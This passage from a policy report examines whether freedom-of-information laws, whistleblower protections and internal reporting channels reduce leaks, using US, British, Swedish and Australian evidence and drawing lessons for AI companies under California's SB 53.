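The model's first prediction is that, among organisations with similar legal protection, leaks will fall more where the people who receive reports act on them. If leaks fall just as much where recipients do nothing, p matters less than it does in the model. According to IZA World of Labor, EU organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, so researchers could compare leaks at organisations just above and just below that size. If the model is right, the channel alone should make little difference, and most of any fall in leaks should come from organisations whose managers respond to reports.

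Second, leaks about matters that a company must publish should fall relative to leaks about matters that it may keep confidential. Using the ratio avoids part of the counting problem. Suppose leaks on published matters fall from 20 a year to 10 while leaks on confidential matters stay at 20, and stricter security raises the share of leaks that come to light from 25% to 50%. Known leaks on published matters would stay at 5, while known leaks on confidential matters would rise from 5 to 10. The ratio of the first to the second would halve, matching the true change. If the true ratio did not fall, that would count against the idea that publication replaces leaks. The method is unreliable if security staff become better at catching one kind of leak than the other.

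The third prediction is that where officials seldom enforce published commitments, a larger share of leaks will consist of evidence that a company broke its own safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic published voluntary frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so leaks from those years could provide a baseline. If the share did not rise above that baseline despite weak enforcement, the idea that disclosure duties give staff more to expose would lose much of its support, unless the companies had started keeping their commitments. An outside audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, could help show whether they had.

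## Have freedom-of-information laws reduced leaks from governments?

No published study seems to have measured leaks before and after a government adopted an FOI law, or compared leaks in countries with stronger and weaker laws. The effect of FOI on leaks is therefore unknown, and the evidence is indirect. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of how the US government handles leaks, suggests that such studies are missing because researchers would struggle to establish which disclosures were leaks, as in the AI cases.

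### The argument that secrecy breeds leaks

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave The New York Times the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American policy in Vietnam. The government tried to stop newspapers from publishing it and lost in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in his opinion that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because careless officials start to ignore the system and ambitious ones manipulate it. He thought a government would protect its real secrets best by disclosing as much as it could. In 1997 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy concluded that people would respect secrecy more if the government used it less.

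David Sobel, a lawyer who works on open government, has made the same argument. Index on Censorship quotes him as writing that the lack of "orderly and reliable procedures" for releasing important official information encourages leaks. His examples are the Pentagon Papers and the diplomatic and military files that WikiLeaks published.

None of these informed judgements rests on a count of leaks. They rest on two arguments. Nobody can leak a document that the government has already released, and officials may take the remaining restrictions more seriously if fewer documents are secret. Pozen, who is sceptical that governments want to end leaks, accepts both points. He notes that the US government classified more than 95 million items in a single year, and cites Morton Halperin, a former official, who observed that vast overclassification makes it hard to persuade staff that talking to the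 press does any harm.

But an FOI law does not necessarily reduce the number of secrets. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts classified records, and it had been in force for four years when the New York Times published the Pentagon Papers. In 1974 Congress told judges to check whether agencies had classified such records properly, but according to Pozen, judges still declined to examine the substance of those decisions. Stewart and Moynihan's argument is therefore a stronger case for classifying fewer records than for giving the public a right to request them.

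An FOI law gives an insider the new option of telling a reporter which record to request. If the agency releases it, the reporter gets an authentic document without the insider handing anything over. This works only if the record is not exempt and the reporter can wait. FOI can also produce stories that look like leaks. Pozen writes that officials often suspect a betrayal when a reporter has only pieced together public material. A government that released more records might therefore accuse its staff of leaking more often.

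### Why governments may tolerate leaks

American presidents regularly denounce leaks, but the federal government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaking to the media between 1917, when the Espionage Act passed, and 2013. Eight of them came under President Obama. Agencies rarely disciplined leakers either. Pozen cites an audit of 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 that found no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust.

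The usual explanation for why leaks are rarely punished is that leakers are hard to catch and a trial could reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks this is only part of the reason. In his account, senior officials leak more than junior ones and benefit from the lack of punishment. The White House often plants stories through anonymous sources. If it punished every unauthorised leak, readers would realise that any unpunished leak had official approval, and the planted stories would lose credibility. Officials also use the press to get a message to a president they can't reach directly. A steady flow of leaks also reassures Congress and the public that they would hear about serious abuses.

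If Pozen is right, opening more records would leave many leaks unaffected. He draws on a list of motives by Stephen Hess, who studied relations between government and the press. Officials leak to feel important, win a reporter's goodwill, help or damage a policy, settle a grudge, test public reaction or expose an abuse. Better access to records could satisfy someone who wants to expose an abuse, but it would do little for an official who wants to block a rival's budget proposal before next week's meeting.

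Leaks may also affect whether a country adopts a strong FOI law. Pozen argues that leaks pacify journalists, members of Congress and campaigners who might otherwise demand less secrecy. He describes two stable arrangements, one with broad secrecy and many leaks, and the other with narrow secrecy and few leaks. If he is right, governments may face more pressure for a strong FOI law when their critics don't learn enough from leaks. Researchers who found few leaks in countries with strong laws could then wrongly conclude that the laws had reduced leaks, even if a lack of leaks was part of why those countries adopted them.

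Sagar (2013), a political scientist, disagrees with Pozen about why leaks persist. He argues that strong public feeling and legal and technological limits, which people easily underestimate, have kept the executive branch from stopping them. Pozen's evidence comes largely from interviews, anecdotes and his own FOIA requests, and he admits that nobody can estimate how often leaks serve officials' interests. If Sagar is right that governments mostly can't stop leaks, the number of leaks depends heavily on what insiders want, and better disclosure through FOI could reduce it. If Pozen is right that senior officials benefit from leaks, some of the people with power over what an agency releases also gain from keeping information scarce, because reporters value a leak more when nobody else has the information.

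### Britain after 2005

Britain's Freedom of Information (FOI) Act came into force in 2005. In *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*, Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) published what they called the first systematic evaluation of FOI anywhere in the world. They interviewed officials, journalists and requesters, ran a survey of requesters, and studied national media stories.

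*More open but not more trusted?* (Worthy, 2010) identified six objectives for the Act and found that it had met the core ones, including greater transparency. Later research also covered local government and Parliament. *Disruptive, dynamic and democratic?* (Worthy and Hazell, 2017) concluded that the Act had made central government more transparent and accountable but had not improved decision-making, public understanding or trust. Reducing leaks was not one of the six objectives, and the published summaries of this research do not report any measured effect on leaks.

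The finding on trust still matters because an insider who distrusts her organisation is less likely to rely on its official disclosures. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Worthy said that few stories based on FOI requests reached the press, and that those that did were generally negative. He added that people's existing distrust shaped what they asked for. This evidence concerns the public rather than an agency's staff, but the British experience gives little reason to expect disclosure alone to make people trust those in charge.

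Critics of the Act predicted a "chilling effect", in which officials would stop giving frank advice, or stop writing it down, in case someone requested it. The Constitution Unit's *Evaluating Freedom of Information* says the Unit's research challenged both this claim and supporters' claim that FOI raises trust. In an article for The Conversation, Worthy called the evidence for a chilling effect "rather slight" and argued that email, the speed of government and the fear of leaks had changed decision-making much more than FOI had. Worthy and Hazell's *Disruptive or beneficial?* reports that an independent commission agreed in 2016 that the Act was "generally working well".

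Interviews can't fully settle whether FOI discourages officials from keeping records. Officials who avoid writing things down leave little evidence of it and may not want to admit it. Others may exaggerate the effect because they dislike the Act. Technology has also changed since the main studies. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, warns that private messaging channels could undermine the Act's benefits. But if fear of leaks damages records more than FOI does, a disclosure law that reduced leaks could improve record-keeping.

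The MPs' expenses scandal, the best-known story connected with the Act, also involved a leak. Journalists had requested details of the claims, and the House of Commons fought the requests in court and lost. While officials were preparing an edited version for release, someone copied the unedited files, and The Daily Telegraph began publishing stories from them in May 2009. The official version came out the following month with addresses blacked out. Without the leak, this would have hidden how some MPs had changed the home on which they claimed expenses. The legal duty had led the Commons to assemble a large digital file, and the planned redactions left more for a leaker to reveal. The Act therefore contributed to the leak, although it would have made some of the same information public without one.

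### Sweden's right to inform the press

Sweden has had a right to see official records since 1766. Its Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, lets anyone see a public body's documents unless a secrecy law covers them. It also gives public employees, among others, a right to pass information to journalists for publication. This right covers some information that officials must normally keep confidential. The authorities generally may not try to identify a journalist's source or punish an employee for using the right.

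The right does not allow officials to deliberately hand over secret documents, some duties of confidentiality override it altogether, and serious offences against national security remain crimes. Since 2023 it has also been a crime in Sweden, in some circumstances, to damage the country's relations with other states or international organisations by revealing secret information.

Sweden has both broad access to records and a legal route for officials to speak to the press, but its example does not show that access reduces leaks. A Swedish official who lawfully tells a reporter about a failure in her agency might count as a leaker in the United States, so part of any difference in leaks between the two countries would come from how each defines a leak. Researchers would also struggle to count these conversations, because Swedish law protects sources from being traced. Sweden has kept both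 rights, which suggests that its lawmakers do not regard access to documents as a full replacement for what employees can tell the press.

### What American leak counts measure

The most detailed public figures on leaks come from the US Justice Department. An agency sends the department a "crimes report", or referral, when it believes someone has disclosed classified information without permission. Steven Aftergood, then at the Federation of American Scientists, used FOIA to obtain many of the yearly totals.

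| Year | Referrals | Year | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 2015 | 18 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2016 | 37 |
| 2011 | 41 | 2017 | 120 |
| 2012 | 46 | 2018 | 88 |
| 2013 | 55 | 2019 | 71 |
| 2014 | 41 | 2020 | 55 |

The figures through 2015 come from Matthews (2016), a Justice Department official. The 2016 figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017), the 2017 and 2018 figures from a Federation of American Scientists article (2019), and the 2019 figure from The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021). The 2020 total comes from Mallory (2023), also of the Justice Department.

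Agencies made an average of about 39 leak referrals a year under Obama and 84 in the first Trump administration. Officials may have leaked more after 2016, but agencies also tried harder to catch them. *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*, by POGO, a watchdog group that sued for more detailed records, found that the CIA alone made 75 referrals in 2017. In the previous ten years, the CIA made 93% of its referrals in the same year it opened a file on the suspected leak. In 2017 the share was 41%, so about 44 of the 75 came from files opened in earlier years.

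If all 44 had counted towards 2016 instead, the totals would have been about 81 for 2016 and 76 for 2017, with no jump. This rough calculation overstates the correction, because some of the files dated from 2014 and 2015. The CIA might also never have referred some of them in an ordinary year, although such differences in referral are another way that enforcement affects the count.

David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, told POGO that White House pressure seemed to have led to a surge in referrals, with a higher share of weak ones. Aftergood suggested that agencies might have begun referring leaks they would once have ignored or handled themselves. But the count also leaves out many disclosures, because agencies do not refer those they consider accidental, insignificant or authorised, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

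Referrals also don't measure how much information got out. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing files from the army analyst Chelsea Manning, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Agencies made only 33 referrals that year, the second-lowest total in the table. Aftergood notes in a commentary for the Federation of American Scientists that neither Manning's disclosures nor Edward Snowden's in 2013 clearly stands out in the data.

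The number of referrals in Trump's second term is unknown, according to Gosztola (2026), *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves*. More recent figures would be just as hard to interpret, because enforcement has become more aggressive. In April 2025, the Justice Department made it easier for prosecutors to subpoena journalists in leak investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*. Such measures could deter some leaks while exposing more of those that still occur.

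The referral counts have a more basic flaw as evidence about FOI, because they cover only classified information, which FOIA exempts. Even a perfect count of these leaks would not show whether the Act had prevented leaks of the records it opens. The series also starts more than forty years after FOIA took effect. Congress strengthened the Act in June 2016, and referrals more than tripled the following year, but a new administration and its campaign against leaks are far more plausible causes than the change in the law.

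### How researchers separated detection from behaviour

Research on corruption faces a similar problem, because the number of convictions depends on both how many officials take bribes and how many get caught. The Student Press Law Center's *Are governments with stronger FOI laws also more corrupt?* (2013) describes a study of 168 countries by Edson Tandoc, then a doctoral student. Countries with long-established access laws tended to have less corruption, but countries that enforced FOI more rigorously tended to have more corrupt governments. Rigorous enforcement might expose more corruption, or corrupt countries might need it more. A comparison at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

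Changes within American states are more informative. After a state replaced a weak FOI law with a strong one, the rate at which courts convicted state and local officials of corruption roughly doubled, then declined over the following years. The early rise suggests that the new law helped investigators catch more offenders. The later decline is consistent with officials committing about a fifth fewer corrupt acts. Conviction rates for federal officials, whom state FOI laws don't cover, showed no similar change, so a general crackdown on corruption is a less likely explanation.

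Suppose, for illustration, that officials commit 100 corrupt acts a year and 10% lead to convictions. A strong FOI law raises that share to 20%, so convictions rise from 10 to 20. Officials then become more careful and commit only 80 corrupt acts a year, so convictions fall to 16. That is still more than before the law, even though corruption has fallen by a fifth.

Researchers could apply this approach to the comparison suggested earlier between leaks on published and confidential matters. But opening government files helps outsiders find evidence of bribery without directly helping an agency identify who spoke to a reporter. An early jump in leaks after a new FOI law would therefore not mean the same thing as an early jump in convictions.

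### Why FOI misses the most leaked subjects

FOIA generally gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request, but the answer can take much longer. Aftergood asked for the referral counts in July 2014 and received them in July 2016. Matthews replied that the chart containing the totals was classified, so the Justice Department extracted the numbers for Aftergood instead. The department processed 157,180 requests in the 2024 financial year, according to its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025).

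Officials also have some discretion over what to release. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025) compared how American state and city agencies answered identical requests sent by the same person at the same time, when some agencies were close to an election and others were not. They found that the incentive to win re-election affects how agencies respond. An insider therefore can't assume that an agency will treat a politically awkward request like any other.

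Exemptions matter even more than delay. FOIA exempts classified information and lets agencies withhold much of the advice officials exchange before a decision. Britain has exemptions for national security and for policy that ministers are still developing. Ministers can also veto some releases, as they did in 2009 with cabinet minutes on the invasion of Iraq.

Security and undecided policy are also subjects that officials often leak about. On 23 February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon leaders, including the country's most senior military officer, had told President Trump that a long war with Iran would be risky. An FOI request for these warnings would almost certainly have failed, because they concerned military plans and a decision not yet made. It would also have been slow. CBS News reports that the Journal received subpoenas about the story on 4 March, well before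 an agency would normally have had to answer a request made on the day of publication.

FOI could therefore work well for spending records, inspection reports and old correspondence without reducing the leaks that worry governments most. An official who wants to influence a decision before it is made gains little from a document that may be released a year later with heavy redactions.

### What carries over to AI companies

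The most relevant lesson for AI companies is that FOI laws don't fully cover security or policy still under discussion. The equivalents at an AI company are model designs, weaknesses in safeguards, and arguments over whether to release a model. Disclosure laws let companies redact much of this, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which rivals could otherwise use to obtain them. Published summaries are therefore more likely to replace leaks about routine test results than leaks about the disputes that led to the OpenAI dismissals.

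Delay should be a smaller problem under SB 53, which requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model, whether or not anyone asks for it. But that report would come too late for an insider who wants to stop the release.

Pozen's argument applies less well to AI companies. Their leaders may benefit from some leaks, such as a hint that an unreleased model is very powerful, which could attract investors. But companies have more power than governments to punish leaks, because they can dismiss an employee without proving a crime in court. They also have a stronger commercial reason to do so, because a leaked design could help their competitors.

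The British research is some reassurance that disclosure duties won't lead companies to write less down. Engineers also need logs and test results to do their jobs, so a company can't easily stop keeping them. But it could more easily avoid putting disagreements about what the results mean in writing. In the earlier fictional case, the company would probably keep the 6-in-50 result, but managers might discuss the engineer's objection to the retest only in person.

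Sweden's approach would be the hardest to copy. In 2017 Sweden extended its legal protection for speaking to the press to cover staff at some private providers of publicly funded services, such as schools and health care. The extension did not cover private companies in general, so staff at an ordinary AI developer would not be protected.

California's annual figures on incident reports begin in 2027. The corruption research also suggests that a rise in the first few years could mean either that AI systems are causing more harm or that companies are getting better at noticing and reporting it. A later fall would be encouraging only if companies were still looking just as hard for incidents, which an outside audit could help to check.

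## Have whistleblower laws for public employees reduced leaks?

FOI laws don't cover classified records, but an official who finds wrongdoing in such a record may still be able to report it under a whistleblower law. No published study seems to have counted leaks before and after a government adopted such a law. The evidence is a few well-documented cases, surveys of public servants and the design of the laws. American intelligence agencies are the closest match to AI companies, because their staff handle sensitive information and may lawfully tell only a few people about it.

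### The routes open to American intelligence staff

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes intelligence staff. Congress gave them a separate route in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, whose history DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out for the Congressional Research Service. An employee or contractor may report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, or a lie to Congress about one. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count. The complaint then goes through three steps:

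1. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible.
2. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate.
3. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency and follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets.

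No court can review how the agency handles the complaint. The third step also prevents her from using this route to approach Congress without her agency knowing. Project On Government Oversight's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* calls this an unnecessary hurdle.

Despite its name, the 1998 Act did not forbid retaliation. In October 2012, President Obama issued a directive, PPD-19, that barred agencies from punishing intelligence employees, or taking away their security clearances, for reporting wrongdoing to a supervisor, an inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence. An employee who lost an appeal within her agency could ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the head of the agency could reject the panel's advice.

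Congress put these protections into law in 2014 and added the intelligence committees to the list of protected recipients. It did not extend them to contractors until January 2018. An agency can defend itself by showing that it would probably have taken the same action without the disclosure. SB 53 requires employers to show this by clear and convincing evidence, which is harder, so on this point a covered employee at an AI company has better protection than an intelligence officer.

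DeVine writes that staff who trust this process are "arguably" more likely to use it than to go outside it, but he cites no figures.

### Thomas Drake

Drake was a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. He objected to what he saw as waste and illegality in its surveillance work, including an expensive programme called Trailblazer. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) reports that he went first to senior NSA officials, then to members of Congress and their staff. When that failed, he joined a complaint some retired colleagues had made to the Department of Defense's inspector general, and asked to remain anonymous. The inspector general's office confirms that he gave interviews and documents to its auditors in 2003.

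The auditors' December 2004 report supported many of Drake's allegations, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, but it was not made public for years. Drake's colleagues had talked about going to the press, and he did so without telling them, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). The Baltimore Sun published a series of articles in 2006. The Washington Times (2011) describes the information he shared with the Sun's reporter as unclassified.

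In 2007 the FBI raided the homes of the people who had complained to the inspector general. In April 2010 prosecutors indicted Thomas Drake on ten counts, accusing him of violating the Espionage Act (Mayer, *Is Thomas Drake an enemy of the state?*, 2011). They dropped all ten charges in June 2011 (PEN America, *Thomas Drake*), and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour instead (McClatchy, *Investigation into whether Pentagon official destroyed evidence dealing with whistleblower*, 2015). His government career was over.

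Using the official channel may have made Drake's position worse. John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, alleges that his colleagues gave Drake's name to the Justice Department. Crane's accusations were unproven when Government Executive (2016) reported them, and a federal watchdog had referred one for detailed investigation. The inspector general's office accepted that Drake was a whistleblower but found no evidence that the NSA had pursued him for it, and the NSA denied retaliating (South China Morning Post's *Pentagon likely destroyed evidence NSA whistle blower case*). Drake's advocates replied that the office had examined only five months of a ten-year complaint (Common Dreams' *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015)).

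### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked at the NSA for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The first story, on 5 June, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. He told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had first reported his concerns to "more than 10 distinct officials", none of whom acted. He also said that whistleblower law did not protect him as a contractor. He thought anyone who reported a concern was more likely to be "flagged as a troublemaker" than to bring reform, according to Mediaite's *Snowden*.

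The House Intelligence Committee rejected this account in a 2016 review. It found no evidence that Snowden had raised concerns about the legality or morality of surveillance with any official. He had not contacted the inspectors general of the NSA, the Pentagon or the intelligence community, or either congressional committee, although the 1998 Act let contractors do so. He emailed the NSA's lawyers in April 2013, but only to ask whether a training course had wrongly ranked executive orders equal to statutes. He had already started downloading files in bulk in July 2012 and approached a journalist that December. The committee also argued that he had some protection, because a Defense Department regulation forbade adverse action against contractors who reported questionable activities.

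The committee's evidence is limited. According to its review, its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the committee's conclusions, including the suggestion that petty disputes at work had motivated him more than principle.

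VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* describes NSA documents obtained through an FOI lawsuit. The agency's investigators had searched Snowden's emails and chats and read interviews with his colleagues. Some colleagues remembered discussing the Constitution and online privacy with him, but none recalled him mentioning a specific NSA programme. One official warned that he could not give "100% assurance" that the searches had missed nothing. In *Vice. Snowden. Fantasy*, Cordero (2016) found nothing in the VICE article to support its headline.

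The committee has the better case that Snowden did not use the channels. No record of a formal complaint about surveillance has emerged, and the one relevant email reads as a question about a training slide. But Snowden was partly right that he lacked protection. The committee concedes that the 1998 Act does not explicitly forbid reprisals, and Congress gave contractors specific protection only after he had left.

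Even a safe channel might not have satisfied Snowden. The government had already briefed the intelligence committees on the phone-records programme, so a complaint about it would have told them little. Snowden wanted the public to judge a programme that the committees had accepted. An AI researcher would be in a similar position if her company's board had already approved the decision she objected to. But Snowden's objection to the programme explains only part of what he took, because the House intelligence committee says that most of the 1.5 million documents he removed had nothing to do with individual privacy.

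### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Trump's rival Joe Biden and Biden's son. The New York Times later reported that the officer had first asked a colleague to take the concerns to the CIA's top lawyer, then spoken to a House committee aide, who suggested filing a formal complaint.

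The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed. According to DeVine, the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, then consulted the White House, whose lawyers said that the president's right to keep some communications confidential covered much of the complaint. The Justice Department then advised that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the president was not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity. Maguire did not send the complaint to Congress. He and the lawyers who advised him worked for the president, whom the complaint accused.

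Atkinson used another provision of the law to tell the committees that the complaint existed. The House committee's chairman made the dispute public on 13 September, and within a week newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported that the complaint concerned Ukraine. On 25 September the White House released a record of the call and Maguire sent the complaint to Congress. The committee published a redacted version the next day. Nobody has shown that the officer leaked anything. The unnamed sources spoke while officials were withholding the complaint. This is consistent with the idea that blocking official channels encourages leaks, but the sources' motives are unknown.

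The officer and the inspector general, Atkinson, both suffered for their roles in the complaint. Trump publicly demanded to know who the officer was, and he removed Atkinson in April 2020. DeVine points out that the law requires an inspector general to protect a complainant's identity but does not stop a journalist or member of Congress from revealing it. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

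| | Drake | Snowden | Ukraine complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried first | Managers, Congress, then the Pentagon's inspector general | By his account, more than ten officials; the House committee found no evidence of this | A CIA lawyer and a committee aide, then the inspector general |
| What the channel did | Supported many of his claims in a report that stayed secret | Received no formal complaint about surveillance, on the available record | Found the complaint credible; other officials delayed it |
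| What reached the press | Reports of waste and mismanagement, three years after he helped the auditors | Secret documents on many programmes | The complaint's subject, through unnamed sources, then the complaint itself through official release |

SB 53 removes one of the obstacles in these cases, because the accused company does not decide whether the state reads a covered employee's report.

### What public servants say in surveys

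The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, has surveyed them about whistleblowing since 1980. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), its first comparison, covered its 1980 and 1983 surveys, soon after Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978. According to a summary by GAO, Congress's auditor, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 had not reported it. The most common reason, given by 53%, was the belief that nothing would be done. The board found no measurable progress between 1980 and 1983 in getting staff to report.

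Congress strengthened the law in 1989. When the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed more than 13,000 employees in 1992, it found some progress in encouraging reports, but a larger share of employees than before said they had suffered reprisals for making them. The Board repeated the survey in 2010. Its *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) found that employees saw less wrongdoing than in 1992, though Moore, writing for Federal News Network, noted that perceived retaliation had not fallen similarly. About a third of employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011).

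Congress strengthened the law again in 2012. In 2016, the board surveyed more than 14,000 employees (Federal News Network's *Employees tell MSPB they’ve seen or experienced more discrimination, whistleblower retaliation*). The share who perceived reprisals against whistleblowers had risen from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*. This rise does not show that the 2012 law made matters worse, because better protection may have made staff more aware of reprisals or encouraged more people to take the risk of reporting. But there is no sign in these figures that the law made staff feel safer.

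Australia's "Whistling While They Work" project, led by A. J. Brown of Griffith University, surveyed 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies in 2006 and 2007, and 7,663 replied. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) reported that 71% had seen some wrongdoing in the previous two years, but only 28% had formally reported the most serious case they saw. In a different study, of Australian federal public servants, only 33% of those who had directly witnessed corruption reported it internally, according to Open Forum's *Public servants shy from blowing the whistle*.

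*Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), the project's main book, found that well over nine in ten public servants who reported wrongdoing first told someone in their own agency, and very few ever went to a journalist. Those who took a concern to an outside watchdog, such as an ombudsman, had usually tried their own agency first.

How agencies treated whistleblowers is less clear. Griffith University said that 22% of whistleblowers in the first study reported bad treatment by managers or co-workers. The second study, *Whistling While They Work 2* (Brown, Lawrence and colleagues, 2019), extended the research to private companies. IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption agency, reported from the later research that whistleblowers described bad treatment in 41% of cases and some negative repercussion in 81%. IBAC also wrote that the proportion of public-sector whistleblowers who suffered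 mistreatment seemed to have changed little in a decade, so the 22% and 41% figures probably measure different things.

In all these surveys, employees who see wrongdoing are far more likely to stay silent than to leak. This fits the earlier model, in which better protection leads to many new reports but prevents few leaks.

### Laws that protect a second step

Britain and Australia go further than the United States by protecting some disclosures to the press when earlier steps fail, much as the EU Directive does. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in both government and business, and sets stricter conditions as the audience widens:

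- A worker may tell her employer if she reasonably believes that the information shows wrongdoing and that reporting it is in the public interest.
- She may tell an officially listed regulator if she also reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that the allegation is substantially true.
- She may tell someone else, such as a journalist, if she is not acting for personal gain and the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or reasonably fear punishment for doing so, or, if no listed regulator covers the matter, fear that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

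A whistleblower can skip the earlier steps if the matter is exceptionally serious. An employment tribunal considers how the employer or regulator responded to any earlier report when it decides whether a wider disclosure was reasonable.

Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 covers federal officials, including contractors' staff. An official who has reported internally may go public if the investigation or the response was inadequate, or if the agency missed the investigation deadline, normally 90 days. The disclosure must reveal no more than necessary and must not, on balance, be against the public interest. A separate rule covers emergencies that threaten health, safety or the environment.

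In the same model, an employee without legal protection did better to leak at once, worth 20 to her, than to report to a weak regulator first, worth about 15. Suppose a stepped law cuts her chance of punishment for going public after a failed report from 80% to 20%. Going public is then worth 40 − 8 = 32, and the two steps together are worth 8 + 0.9 × 32, or about 37, so she reports first. But if the regulator acts only 10% of the time, the story still reaches the press in the other 90% of cases. The law gives officials an earlier chance to fix the problem, but leaks fall partly because some disclosures to the press are now lawful and no longer count as unauthorised.

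No evaluation seems to have measured either Act's effect on unauthorised disclosures. Both Acts also leave out the information most like an AI company's secrets. The British Act does not cover intelligence agency staff, or disclosures that are themselves a crime, as many leaks of official secrets are. The Australian Act does not allow anyone to give intelligence information to the press.

The Australian conditions have also proved hard to rely on. In 2023 a court ruled that the Act did not protect the steps Richard Boyle, the tax official, took to gather evidence before he made his disclosure. *Safeguarding Our Democracy* (Brown, 2019) called for the Act to be comprehensively overhauled or replaced, with new criteria for when disclosures outside official channels remain protected. Brown was speaking after federal police had raided journalists over stories based on leaked documents. The Act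 had therefore not ended serious leaks, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

### Why famous leakers are a poor sample

Drake and Snowden became famous because official channels failed, or because they didn't use them. An employee whose report got a problem fixed quietly would rarely appear in the news. The House committee says it routinely receives disclosures from contractors under the 1998 Act, and the public knows of almost none of those people.

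Suppose 10,000 public servants each see something seriously wrong and, as in the Australian survey, 28% report it. Of the 2,800 who report, 28 later leak because nothing happens. Of the 7,200 who stay silent, seven leak. Although 99% of those who reported never leaked, a researcher who studied only the 35 leakers would find that 80% had tried the official channel first, and might conclude that official channels usually fail. The leak rate is still about ten times higher among those who reported, but that does not mean that reporting caused them to leak, since they may have been more alarmed from the start.

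The surveys have the opposite bias. They mostly reach current government employees, so they miss people who resigned or lost their jobs over a disclosure. Two-thirds of the Australians who received the questionnaire did not return it, and people who committed a crime by leaking may not admit it even in an anonymous survey. The true share who go to the press is therefore probably higher than the surveys suggest, but it would have to be many times higher for leaking to be common.

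### Channels on paper and channels that act

The surveys support the idea that staff are more likely to use a reporting channel if it acts on what they report. The board's 2011 report, *Blowing the Whistle* (Government Publishing Office), found that employees were more likely to tell management about a problem if they believed management wanted to know and would deal with it. This is a correlation, and people inclined to report may simply think better of their managers. But it fits the 1983 finding that employees most often stayed silent because they thought reporting would be futile, which a ban on retaliation doesn't address.

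The American cases support the same conclusion, though there are only three. The Pentagon's auditors investigated Drake's claims and supported many of them, but he saw no result that satisfied him and went to the press. In 2019 Inspector General Atkinson pushed an officer's complaint forward against the wishes of officials above him, and Congress had it in about six weeks. The officer had better legal protection than Drake, but it would have achieved little if Atkinson had accepted Maguire's decision and told nobody.

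No survey has yet tested whether more internal reports lead to fewer leaks. The evidence from government therefore gives AI companies good reason to expect more internal reports if they act on the ones they receive, but only weak reason to expect fewer leaks. It gives them even less reason to expect either result from simply having a reporting channel.

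## Do reporting channels in companies keep concerns out of the press?

Researchers have been able to compare what a company's staff reported with what later happened to the company, a kind of evidence that is mostly lacking for governments. But the main studies counted reports, lawsuits or signs of fraud rather than leaks to the press, so any conclusions about leaks are inferences.

### Companies that receive more reports

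The largest study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting hotlines for other companies. The reports dated from 2004 to 2017, according to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*. The study compared later lawsuits against companies whose staff used the system heavily with those against companies whose staff used it little.

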